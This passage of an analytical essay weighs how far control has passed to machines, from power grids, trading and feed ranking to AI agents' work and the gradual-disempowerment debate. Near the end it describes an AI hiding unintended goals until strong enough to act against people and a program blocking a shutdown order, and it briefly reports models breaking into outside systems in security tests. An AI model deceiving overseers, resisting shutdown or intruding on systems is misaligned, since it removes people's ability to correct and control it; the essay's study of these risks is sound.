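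A mixture of Hie's designed phages killed strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural one, a result that bears directly on Joy's example of resistant bacteria. If designers can make new phages as quickly as bacteria become resistant, they have something closer to a control loop than doctors had with antibiotics, although a test in laboratory dishes is weak evidence about bacteria in hospitals. The editors had also predicted wide agreement on the ethics of genetic control, which has not happened. In a commentary published with the phage study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, because screening was still voluntary.

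### Laboratories that run themselves

Workshop participants expected converging technologies to transform scientists' work. AI has done much of this in mathematics and computing, where research doesn't require physical experiments, but transforming laboratory work is harder.

*China opens first unmanned AI-driven laboratory in Shanghai* (Lin, 2026) reported in July on a laboratory that can do research without human operators. Its developers had finished trials in biomedicine, energy materials and the mixing of formulations. The description fits the blue goo concern quite well, but it covers only the handling of equipment and doesn't establish who chooses the research problems.

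Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built AutoLabs, a program that turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a chemistry robot. A person reviews each plan before the robot starts. The researchers tested 20 versions of the program on five experiments, ten times each. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the final version wrote instructions the robot could load every time for four of the experiments, with occasional trouble on the fifth, but the robot fully carried out only two of the five.

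The other is at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where a system runs the full cycle of yeast research. It searched about 60,000 recorded facts for patterns and combined them with measurements of the cells' chemistry to produce 1,933 hypotheses. A language model then helped to design tests, robots did much of the handling, and the results guided the next questions. One finding was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. Researchers still did some of the physical work and set the limits of the inquiry, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. Scientists could also give the robots different work if they disliked the results.

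### Through the nanoscale or through software?

Workshop participants expected tools for manipulating atoms to bring the fields together, but computing mostly did so instead. Evo's designers trained a model on a huge number of existing genomes, and a DNA-synthesis machine made the sequences it generated. They did not need to manipulate atoms to find out what makes a genome work. Neuralink's system also needs software to turn the activity of neurons into the movement of a cursor.

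Roco has changed his list of founding fields accordingly, and artificial intelligence now has its own basic unit, the "logic step". *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation* (Helbing and Ienca, 2024) went further and defined convergence mainly by the spread of sensors and computing through objects and living things.

Nanotechnology still deserves some credit, because it supplies the nanoscale parts in the chips that run the software, but the workshop gave it a different role. We can therefore judge how much machines control by looking at the systems that already run on ordinary computers.

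Helbing and Ienca name several systems that machines help run: power grids that balance renewable energy, farms that use drones and satellites, and cities that manage traffic, waste and even policing. These examples show how widely people use such systems, but not whether people or machines make the final decisions. A machine may only advise, so that nothing happens until a person acts. It may act unless a person stops it. Or it may act alone, too fast or too often for anyone to intervene, although people can still change its settings later.

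### Electricity grids

An electricity grid combines automatic control, automatic control that people can overrule, and machine advice. Supply has to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow slightly and the frequency drops below its target, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe. Governors on the generators respond within seconds, a job nobody could do by hand. A central computer sends power stations new instructions every few seconds, and in the large American markets another program recalculates every five minutes how much each plant should produce. Engineers in a control room can overrule both of these central programs. The newer machine-learning systems mostly give advice, for example by forecasting demand and the output of wind farms.

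Software increasingly manages customers' equipment as well. On the evening of 29 July 2025, companies in California tested more than 100,000 home batteries together. The batteries supplied an average of about 535 megawatts for two hours, as much as a fair-sized power station. Their owners had joined voluntarily and could leave the program.

The devices with the most freedom are protection relays, which disconnect a line or a plant in a fraction of a second if the voltage or current goes outside its limits. Many follow rules too simple to be called intelligent. On 28 April 2025, voltage rose too high on the Spanish grid and power plants began to disconnect automatically. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, which caused more plants to disconnect. The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than half a minute, before the operators could do anything useful. It took staff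 until about four the next morning to restore the Spanish transmission grid.

In a smaller event in Virginia in July 2024, faults on a power line made the voltage dip several times, and data centres automatically switched to their own backup supplies. The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability there, reported that operators had not expected to lose so much demand at once. Some of the data centres' equipment counted the dips and, after three within a minute, stayed off the grid until somebody reconnected it by hand.

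In both cases the machines acted alone, and no human or machine controlled the result. These serious failures support the worry about dependence, but they are weak evidence that machines rule, because each device was only protecting its own equipment.

### Financial trading

Speed has had the same effect on the stock market. By most estimates, high-frequency firms do about half of American share trading, and their computers can place and cancel orders in millionths of a second. A trader cannot approve each order, so people write the strategy, limit how much the program may buy or lose, and watch it. European rules require trading firms to have a kill function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. In the United States, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent during the day.

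The right to stop a program is less useful if nobody can tell what the program is doing. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed faulty trading software and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had the right to switch the software off, but they spent most of that time trying to find the fault, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse.

Cryptocurrency exchanges give machines more freedom. When a trader has borrowed to bet on a price and the price moves the wrong way, the exchange's program closes the bet without the trader's approval. On 10 and 11 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, such programs closed more than $19 billion of bets in about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. The forced sales lowered prices, which triggered more forced sales.

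Trading is unusual within finance, though. A 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 55 per cent of the firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Firms were much more willing to let a program sort applications or flag suspicious payments than to let it make the final decision.

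### The ranking of news and posts

Social media companies let machines act alone on a scale that no editor has ever worked at. In the code that X published in January 2026, a model estimates how likely a user is to like, repost, answer or block each available post. If pᵢ is the probability of one of these reactions and wᵢ is a weight, the post's score is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

and the highest scores go to the top. A like has a positive weight and a block a negative one. Nobody at X chooses the posts one by one, but people at X do choose the weights.

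Programs now select most of what many social media users see. In November 2025 James Boasberg, the judge in an American competition case against Meta, found that people spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent much of the rest watching videos from strangers that a program had picked. Programs also remove posts. TikTok said in 2025 that automated systems found and removed more than 85 per cent of the material it deleted for breaking its rules. Users can appeal to have a post restored after it has been removed.

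Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether the algorithms that choose what people see also change their political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount.

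The two studies are compatible, because removing a ranking is different from designing one to change a particular feeling. A two-point shift in ten days is real influence. It would matter a lot if it added up over years and across hundreds of millions of people, but neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether it does. Control would require bringing public opinion to a chosen state and keeping it there, and nobody has shown that a platform can do that.

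People can also regain some control over how their feeds are ranked. European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make that option easy to find and to stop its apps from switching users back to the profile-based feed.

### Farms

Roco and Bainbridge expected networks of cheap sensors to monitor crops and animals constantly. Farmers have such sensors now, but they still use most of them only as a guide. When a probe or a satellite image suggests that a field is dry, the farmer decides whether to water it.

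Weed sprayers are an exception. John Deere's See & Spray has 36 cameras on its boom. A computer detects weeds as the machine moves and opens nozzles only above them. The driver decides which field to treat and how sensitive the detector should be, but can't check each plant. John Deere reported that farmers used the system on more than five million acres in 2025 and cut their use of the herbicides concerned by nearly half. The United States has about 380 million acres of cropland, so even if all the treated acres were American and none were counted twice, they would make up little more than 1 per cent of it.

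### Rivers and coasts

Water managers have automated more than most farmers have. In the irrigation district around the Goulburn and Murray rivers in Australia, a modernisation scheme costing about A$2 billion replaced hand-operated gates with motorised ones. When a farmer orders water, the system opens gates along the canal in sequence, measures the water level at each, and adjusts them as the water moves. The scheme's managers estimate that it saves 429 billion litres a year, mostly by reducing leaks, evaporation and overflow at the ends of the canals. This is a working version of the imaginary basin's loop, but it covers only the canals. The river's flow still depends largely on the weather, and governments decide how much water the district may have.

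Unusually, a computer decides when to close the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from the North Sea. A program forecasts the water level in Rotterdam and closes the barrier's two floating gates, each 210 metres long, if the forecast is more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level. Staff stand by to take over. The designers gave the decision to a computer because they thought people were more likely to make a mistake in a storm. In December 2023, high water triggered an automatic closure for the first time. It helps that the task is easy to define and that hardly anyone disputes the goal of keeping the sea out.

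People want different things from the Colorado River, which Allenby had to include in a study of Phoenix's water. Under rules the US government adopted in 2007 after negotiating with the seven states on the river, officials run a computer model each August to project Lake Mead's level on 1 January. If the projected level is below 1,075 feet, the southern states get less water. In August 2025 the projection was about 1,056 feet, so Arizona had to give up 512,000 acre-feet in 2026, about 18 per cent of its yearly share.

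No official chose the size of Arizona's water cut that August. It followed from a model's measurement and a table of cuts that people had negotiated years before. They gave the rules an end date in 2026 so that the states would have to bargain again. The parties accept the model's measurement partly because they know how it can affect them.

Better forecasts may increase this kind of influence. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing forecasts from an AI model alongside its older physics-based model, and found the AI model up to 20 per cent better on some measures. Dam operators and flood agencies still decide how to respond to the rain.

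### Wild animals

Machines have much less control of ecosystems, and much of that control is limited to one species in one place. Perhaps the purest example is the Felixer, an Australian device for killing feral cats. It uses sensors to detect the shape and movement of passing animals. If these match a cat's, it squirts poison onto the cat's fur without a person's approval, and the cat later licks it off. In a trial in South Australia, researchers put 20 Felixers in a fenced area of 26 square kilometres, and the number of cats fell by about two-thirds in six weeks.

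The trial shows that a machine can decide on its own to kill an animal, but that decision is a small part of controlling a population. Australia covers 7.7 million square kilometres and has between two and six million feral cats, depending on rainfall. Cats outside the fence breed and move in.

Fisheries scientists use models of whole seas to advise on catches, but governments set the quotas. For 2026 the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which estimates fish stocks, advised against catching any cod in the North Sea and neighbouring waters. Britain, Norway and the European Union instead cut the quota by 44 per cent.

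Gene drives could one day alter wild populations far more thoroughly than poison or quotas, but a government can still stop research on them. In August 2025, Target Malaria, an international research project, released a small number of genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. The mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive and were meant only as a step towards one. Within two weeks, the government suspended the project's work in the country.

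### What general AI agents can do unaided

The machines described so far each do one job, but the "super machines" of *The Big Down* would have to do many. The nearest thing to them is the general AI agent, a program that can use a computer to carry out whatever task a person gives it.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, measured how well such agents do paid work. They gave agents the briefs for projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. People then judged whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, the company reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus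 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a less favourable result the same month. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, its staff gave six models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, though the best came fairly close, with Fable 5.2 averaging 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with a first attempt and miss the important findings, and they rated their own work above better work by people.

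The results differ partly because the standards do. A freelance client buys a finished drawing or video and can see whether it is good enough. Epoch's tasks depended more on judging what was worth finding out. Running a city or managing a river would also require a lot of that judgment, as well as the ability to notice when one's own plan is bad. So the Epoch result is probably the better guide to how ready agents are for control, while the Remote Labor Index better shows how fast they are changing. In both cases, a person wrote the brief and could reject the work.

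Software agents have become useful faster than they have gained the compatibility with human goals that Roco and Bainbridge predicted. During security tests in 2026, models from several companies entered real outside systems, though breaking into a system is still much easier than running one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes the incidents involving Anthropic's own models.

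### Use and authority

A good test of machine control is whether people could take decisions back from the machines, and what they would lose by doing so. The number of users is a worse test, because billions of people can use machines for something without the machines having authority over it.

| Machine's task | How people can take it back | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking posts | Choose a feed in order of time, or change the weights | Some users would be bored and some companies poorer |
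| Trading shares | Cancel a firm's orders or close the exchange | Buying and selling would become slower and dearer |
| Spraying weeds | Spray the whole field | More herbicide |
| Closing the Rotterdam barrier | Staff close it themselves | A greater risk of error in a storm |
| Balancing a grid and protecting its equipment | Change the settings, but not do the work by hand | Without the automatic controls, a blackout |

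Only the last row comes close to Kaczynski's claim that people would depend on machines too much to turn them off. Engineers have relied on automatic grid controls for decades, and modern cities would be in great danger without them. Yet engineers still choose the target frequency, replace the relays and rewrite the limits, and they restarted the system in Spain after it failed.

People could legally and technically take back any authority that the systems described here have, but some users have far less power to do so than others. An Instagram user can pick a different feed, but only Meta can change the weights, and a farmer cannot rewrite the software in a sprayer.

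People can also lose some control over a machine while keeping the formal power to overrule it. TikTok's moderators can reverse any of the machine's deletions, but they can't review them all, so in practice they can only correct some mistakes and change the settings. If they stopped checking a sample of the machine's work, they would keep the same formal powers but no longer know when to use them.

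## How could control pass to machines without anyone choosing it?

According to the argument for gradual loss of control, a whole society could forget when to overrule its machines, as moderators can. Machines come to make many decisions better or more cheaply than people, so people delegate those decisions. Companies and governments that delegate outdo their rivals, who then copy them or fail. People get less practice at making decisions and check less of the machines' work. Eventually, so much depends on the machines that switching them off would do more harm than anyone is willing to accept. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because each change can make sense for the people who make it.

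Kaczynski had outlined this drift, and by 2002 people were debating it publicly. According to Greenpeace's *Science debate 3* (2002), speakers at an event on nanotechnology, AI, robotics and biotechnology had to consider whether people would "even notice" that they had handed control of their lives to their creations. One speaker, Robin Grove-White, thought chaos might follow instead, when the new products reached a public that no longer accepted assurances from business and government on trust.

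*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is the fullest recent version of the argument. It adds a reason why institutions might stop serving people altogether, but still depends on the simpler claims about delegation, competition and skill.

### Better decisions

There are often good reasons for delegating work to machines. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 with the usual double reading, and they had 44 per cent less reading to do.

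Keeping a person in charge can even make the result worse. In another trial that Sánchez reviewed, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 74 per cent for those with ordinary reference works and 76 for those who could also consult GPT-4, a now long outdated AI model. GPT-4 on its own scored 92. The trial used only six cases, on paper rather than in a hospital, and didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. But results like this lead to the catch-22 described in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), in which people can either insist on deciding for themselves and get worse outcomes, or submit to the machine.

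Still, people can delegate a decision without losing control of it, as they do with a thermostat. A machine that follows instructions remains a tool, and a better tool gives its user more control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which people keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which is about how people use chatbots, similarly argues that following a machine's advice is harmless in itself but becomes a problem when it distorts people's picture of reality or replaces their own values.

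This objection holds for any single decision if somebody can check whether the machine did what people wanted, but checking costs money.

### What review costs

Suppose an agency uses a program to make 1,000,000 decisions a year on benefit claims, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are wrong. Reviewing one decision takes a person six minutes and costs $5. Reviewing every decision would cost $5 million and require about 54 full-time staff. Reviewing a random 1 per cent would cost $50,000 and take one person about half the year, but that sample would contain only about 10 of the 1,000 errors.

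The sample is useful for roughly estimating how many errors there are, but not for finding them cheaply, because each one still costs $5,000 to find. Chance alone would move the count between about 4 and 16 in most years, so the agency would probably notice if the error rate doubled, but not if it rose by a fifth.

As the program improves, review looks like worse value. If only 100 decisions a year are wrong, finding each one costs $50,000. Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the correct decisions, full review creates about 10,000 errors while removing at most 1,000. A manager who cared only about the claimants might therefore abolish full review.

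These averages don't show that the manager would also become less able to notice when many errors share a cause. Suppose that 200 of the errors come from one fault, which makes the program reject every claim of a rare kind. The sample misses all 200 about one year in seven, and in other years it usually includes one to three of them, which look like unrelated mistakes. Claimants who appeal will point out some errors at no cost to the agency, but hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too large. The agency has also gone from 54 people who look at claims all day to one who does so half the time.

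Keeping all 54 might not help. A reviewer who handles 80 decisions a day sees an error about once every two and a half weeks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people asked to approve too many requests may start approving them by habit. It also describes a worse arrangement, in which an organisation keeps a person in the chain only to take the blame.

### Rivals

A benefits agency has no competitors and can pay for review if the government lets it. An insurer that earned $3 on each claim would lose $2 on each one it paid $5 to review. Kulveit and colleagues expect such competitive pressure to spread well beyond routine work, to investment and the choice of suppliers, until firms with strict human oversight can no longer compete. They add that an employer can copy a program at will but has to train each worker for years, and that governments tax and regulate human labour far more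 heavily than machine labour. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would leave fewer people able to do the work and help make the expectation come true.

Businesses compete on speed as well as price, so once one of them runs at the speed of machines, its rivals need machines to keep up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this process self-reinforcing dependence.

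But rules can limit what competition rewards. If a law requires every insurer to have a person review each rejected claim, insurers that do so are at no disadvantage, and customers pay slightly more. Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules but regard them mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. The pressure to delegate is therefore probably strongest between countries, which have no common government, and weakest for organisations without competitors, such as a city's water company.

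### Lost skill and deference

Researchers have begun to measure how working with AI affects people's abilities. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced a system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of procedures. In the three months after, they found one in only 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without AI. The comparison covered 1,443 procedures. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, since the clinics didn't assign patients at random and the mix of patients may have changed. If the effect is real, patients could still be better off while the system is on, since similar software raised the rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in a randomised trial elsewhere. But the doctors would have become dependent on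 the system, because without it they would find fewer adenomas than they did before it arrived.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of a smaller effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems. They gave some people an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, against 74 per cent for people who never had it. The two groups may have differed in ability, so the researchers repeated the test with 585 people and a better check on skill, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. People who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems, but in the repeat that difference could have been chance. Those who had asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, while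 those who had asked for hints did about as well as people with no assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not be the reason.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect builds up over years or wears off by the next morning. Even the larger gap is far less severe than a whole population losing the ability to do fractions.

The evidence on deference is more worrying for anyone who relies on human review. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced. The researchers had made nearly a third of the suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have. In a separate study, wrong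 advice did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, so part of the problem is deference to advice from any source.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for people's habit of accepting a chatbot's answers even when they are wrong. They gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). People accepted the wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

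A reviewer should at least be able to say that a case is unclear. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this with questions about small visual details in films, chosen because AI usually gets them wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions. People who could ask for an AI's answer declined 3 per cent, although all the AI's answers were wrong. In another, access to AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 and lowered their share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent. Small payments for accuracy, with equal fines for mistakes, made people somewhat more careful but left most of the effect in place.

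People do learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI over five conversations. Some of the AIs always argued for the wrong answer. Such an AI persuaded people 21 per cent of the time when they saw the correct answer after each conversation, and 48 per cent of the time when they didn't. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been right was no more persuasive. Human review is one of the main ways the benefits agency learns that its program was wrong, so cutting review to 1 per cent also reduces the information its staff can use to judge how far to trust the program.

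People also ignore machines that are right. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was correct 75 per cent of the time, and people overrode it in 31 per cent of trials, mostly when it was correct. They can have been right in at most 64 per cent of trials, so they would have done better by always following the AI. Richer displays of the AI's reasoning made them follow it more often, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The trouble with human review is more that people often can't tell when to object than that they are too obedient.

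None of this affects anyone's legal authority. The agency's staff may still reverse any decision, and voters may still replace the government. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical future in which people keep their votes and offices while real power moves to automated processes, because each decision that bypasses people leaves them less able to judge the next. People have kept legal authority while losing real power before. British monarchs can still in principle refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. This precedent is also evidence against a quiet drift, because Parliament had beheaded one king and driven out another before the monarchs stopped resisting. Only the last stage, when the veto became unusable through disuse, was peaceful.

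### Switching off

Owners and voters can reverse a delegation, but they may have to do it slowly. Suppose the benefits agency wants people to decide claims again, and each decision takes an hour. It would need more than 500 trained staff, and it has one half-time reviewer. If it switched the program off tonight, a million people would wait for their money. It could switch the program off safely after three years of hiring and training staff, though this would cost money. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a stage of "irreversible entanglement", when a society can't remove AI from essential services without risking collapse and people have lost the skills to take over. The agency's dependence would not be irreversible, because people can relearn how to decide claims.

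*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a suitably strict standard, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over the decisions that matter and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Neither dependence alone nor a temporary loss of control meets that standard. People can also depend on machines in general without depending on any particular one. The agency, for example, could replace its program with a competitor's.

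The loss of control would become permanent only if something stopped people from reversing it. Competition might stop them, if no country dared to spend years retraining its officials while its rivals moved ahead. The public might also see no reason to bother, because the machines' decisions seemed good enough.

### Fisheries, forests and water

Reversal can be harder in nature, because management may change a system until it is no longer stable without a manager. Suppose a sea can support 100,000 tonnes of some fish, and a stock of N tonnes grows each year by

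0.4 × N × (1 − N/100,000)

tonnes. A cautious government allows boats to catch 6,400 tonnes a year. The stock settles at 80,000 tonnes, where growth equals the catch, and it will recover from any shock that leaves more than 20,000.

A program then starts counting the fish continuously and cuts the quota at the first sign of decline. This makes it safe to catch 9,600 tonnes in a normal year, 50% more than before. The stock settles at 60,000 tonnes, and the ports build canneries for the extra fish. If somebody now switches the program off and leaves the quota at 9,600 tonnes, the stock can recover only from shocks that leave more than 40,000 tonnes. A disease that killed 25,000 tonnes, which would have done no lasting harm under the old quota, would now cut the stock to 35,000 tonnes. The stock would then shrink by only 500 tonnes in the first year but disappear in the seventeenth.

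The government can avoid this by returning to the old quota before it switches the program off. But the ports would then lose a third of their catch, so they would have good reason to vote to keep the program.

People fell into this trap in managing forests and water long before AI. When firefighters put out every small fire, dead wood builds up, and the fire that eventually escapes them is worse. After some decades they can't simply stop putting out small fires. In the Netherlands, about a quarter of which lies below sea level, drained peat sinks, so people have to pump more water to keep the same land dry.

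People can depend on machines to maintain a landscape and still control it themselves. The Dutch have relied on windmills and pumps for centuries, and elected water boards still help decide how high the water should be. Machine control would be a greater danger if a program balanced the needs of so many farms, fish and forests that no board could predict the effects of overruling it, and if a mistake could cause irreversible harm, such as the loss of a species.

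### Why institutions might stop serving people

The main concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* is less that people will lose skills than that institutions will stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the larger reason, they think, is that these institutions have never been able to work without people. If machines can do the work, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and voting and striking also lose some of their force.

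Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American economic output, and by the paper's figures about 60 per cent of output has gone to labour for more than a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If machines replaced that work, wages would disappear, and firms would turn to whoever still had money. The paper describes a milder outcome, in which people live well but direct a shrinking share of the economy, and an extreme one, in which machine-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

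Culture has had a similar limit. Harmful ideas have often spread, but an ideology needed living followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Machines that write, recommend and respond to ideas could keep such an ideology going even with few healthy believers. The paper's nearest real example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading.

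The argument about the state is the most developed. Governments need people's taxes, so they have a reason to educate them and keep them productive. They also need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, officials and judges to apply the law, and most citizens to obey it without force. Machines could provide the revenue, the policing and much of the administration. The authors compare such a state to the "rentier states" that live on oil, where governments depend less on taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

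The comparison with oil-rich countries is useful, but it also shows that the argument is incomplete. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, but it won't necessarily stop. Norway has grown very rich on oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil.

Past automation is another reason for doubt. Machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people went on running the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, while AI may eventually do nearly all mental work, including whatever people would move into. That is a fair answer if AI gets that far, because past automation would then be a poor guide. The AI agents of late 2026 still fell short of an employee's standard in judging what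 matters, so the old pattern could continue for now.

According to the paper, people also cannot count on one institution to rescue the others. If machines take most jobs and the government taxes their owners to support everyone else, people still have an income, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on its payments, which gives the state power over them.

### The replies

The fullest reply is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Its writer, who labels it "very rough", accepts that wages may vanish but argues that people would still own the machines and so receive what the machines earn. If machines somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it. People with money would also decide which films and ideas found an audience. The writer doubts that the heads of the leading states and AI companies,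 a few dozen people at most, would let themselves lose control, since truthful machines would warn them if they were about to.

The essay concludes that the convincing versions of the argument turn into arguments about one of two other dangers. Either the machines don't do what people want, which is the familiar problem of misaligned AI, or they obey a few people and everyone else loses power. The writer guesses, without a calculation, that obedient machines disempowering everybody is about ten times less likely than either of those dangers. The writer also tried to build a stronger version of the argument and found it "more convincing than I expected". In that version, about twenty companies compete to sell AIs that flatter their users and play down the danger, and the people who still want the truth become a shrinking minority.

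Kulveit answered objections of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. People who are asked about the economy say that the state will regulate it, and when they are asked about the state, they say that culture will restrain it. Kulveit compares this to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another cup. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture are all coming to need people less. This is a good criticism of the reply about ownership, because shares are worth only what courts and police will enforce. But it doesn't show that the institutions must all fail together. If the courts kept working ten years longer than culture did, people might use that time to repair the other institutions.

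Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios like Kulveit's because every feedback in them makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies, fought over them and changed their course. Jedlička expects conflict over AI to begin before the machines are good enough to take over, because people will see them coming. In 2002, Grove-White had expected the public to react in much the same way.

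Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance to handing control to machines and give reasons why it might fail, such as police forces that use AI to predict unrest, but they don't estimate how strong it would be. Burkina Faso's government took less than two weeks to suspend work on modified mosquitoes, and this kind of reaction could stop many handovers long before they became irreversible. But it depends on people noticing the change, and a mosquito release is easier to notice than an agency cutting its reviewers.

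The essay on the Alignment Forum also argues that a slow danger leaves time to respond, but that depends on whether anyone can measure it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that people may not notice small losses of authority until they have already given it up. Without an agreed measure, experts are mostly guessing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, one anonymous participant put the chance of catastrophe from lost human agency at 10 per cent if nothing changed and 5 per cent with low-cost precautions. Another thought users were mainly responsible for avoiding the problem.

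### Drift and seizure

A machine could also take control suddenly. In the usual scenario, an AI system has goals that its makers didn't intend, hides them until it is strong enough, and then acts against people, perhaps together with other machines. Gradual loss of control doesn't require a system with a goal or a plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this gradual loss as unintentional and as the work of many systems and people, with no single defining event.

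Engineers can test a machine for deception or for resistance to being switched off, and bad results are evidence that it might try to seize control. But a machine could pass all these tests and still contribute to the drift, because the drift comes from people's reasons for using it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system do what its designers intend, which would largely prevent a seizure, isn't enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

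The two paths can also combine. A machine that wanted power could take it more easily from people who had already handed over their payrolls and power stations, and it might encourage them to hand over more. But the evidence for each path is different. If the benefits agency's program blocked the director's order to shut down, that would be a sign of seizure. It would be drift if the program would shut down at once, but the director never gave the order because nobody at the agency could decide claims without it.

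## Would a machine-run defence system become the ruler?

Control can pass to machines gradually over decades, but a government that feared a very fast attack might hand it over deliberately. The older meaning of "blue goo" was a proposal for such a defence, run by police nanorobots. They would have to watch everywhere and act before anyone could object, and a system that can do both already has much of the control that the newer meaning warns about.

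### Active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that introduced gray goo, Drexler also proposed defending against it with automated "active shields". These would work somewhat like white blood cells and fight dangerous replicators of every kind. Because the shields would have to beat anything an intelligent enemy could design, Drexler wanted their builders to play both sides of an arms race in the laboratory, helped by AI systems that might give them the equivalent of a million years' lead in technology.

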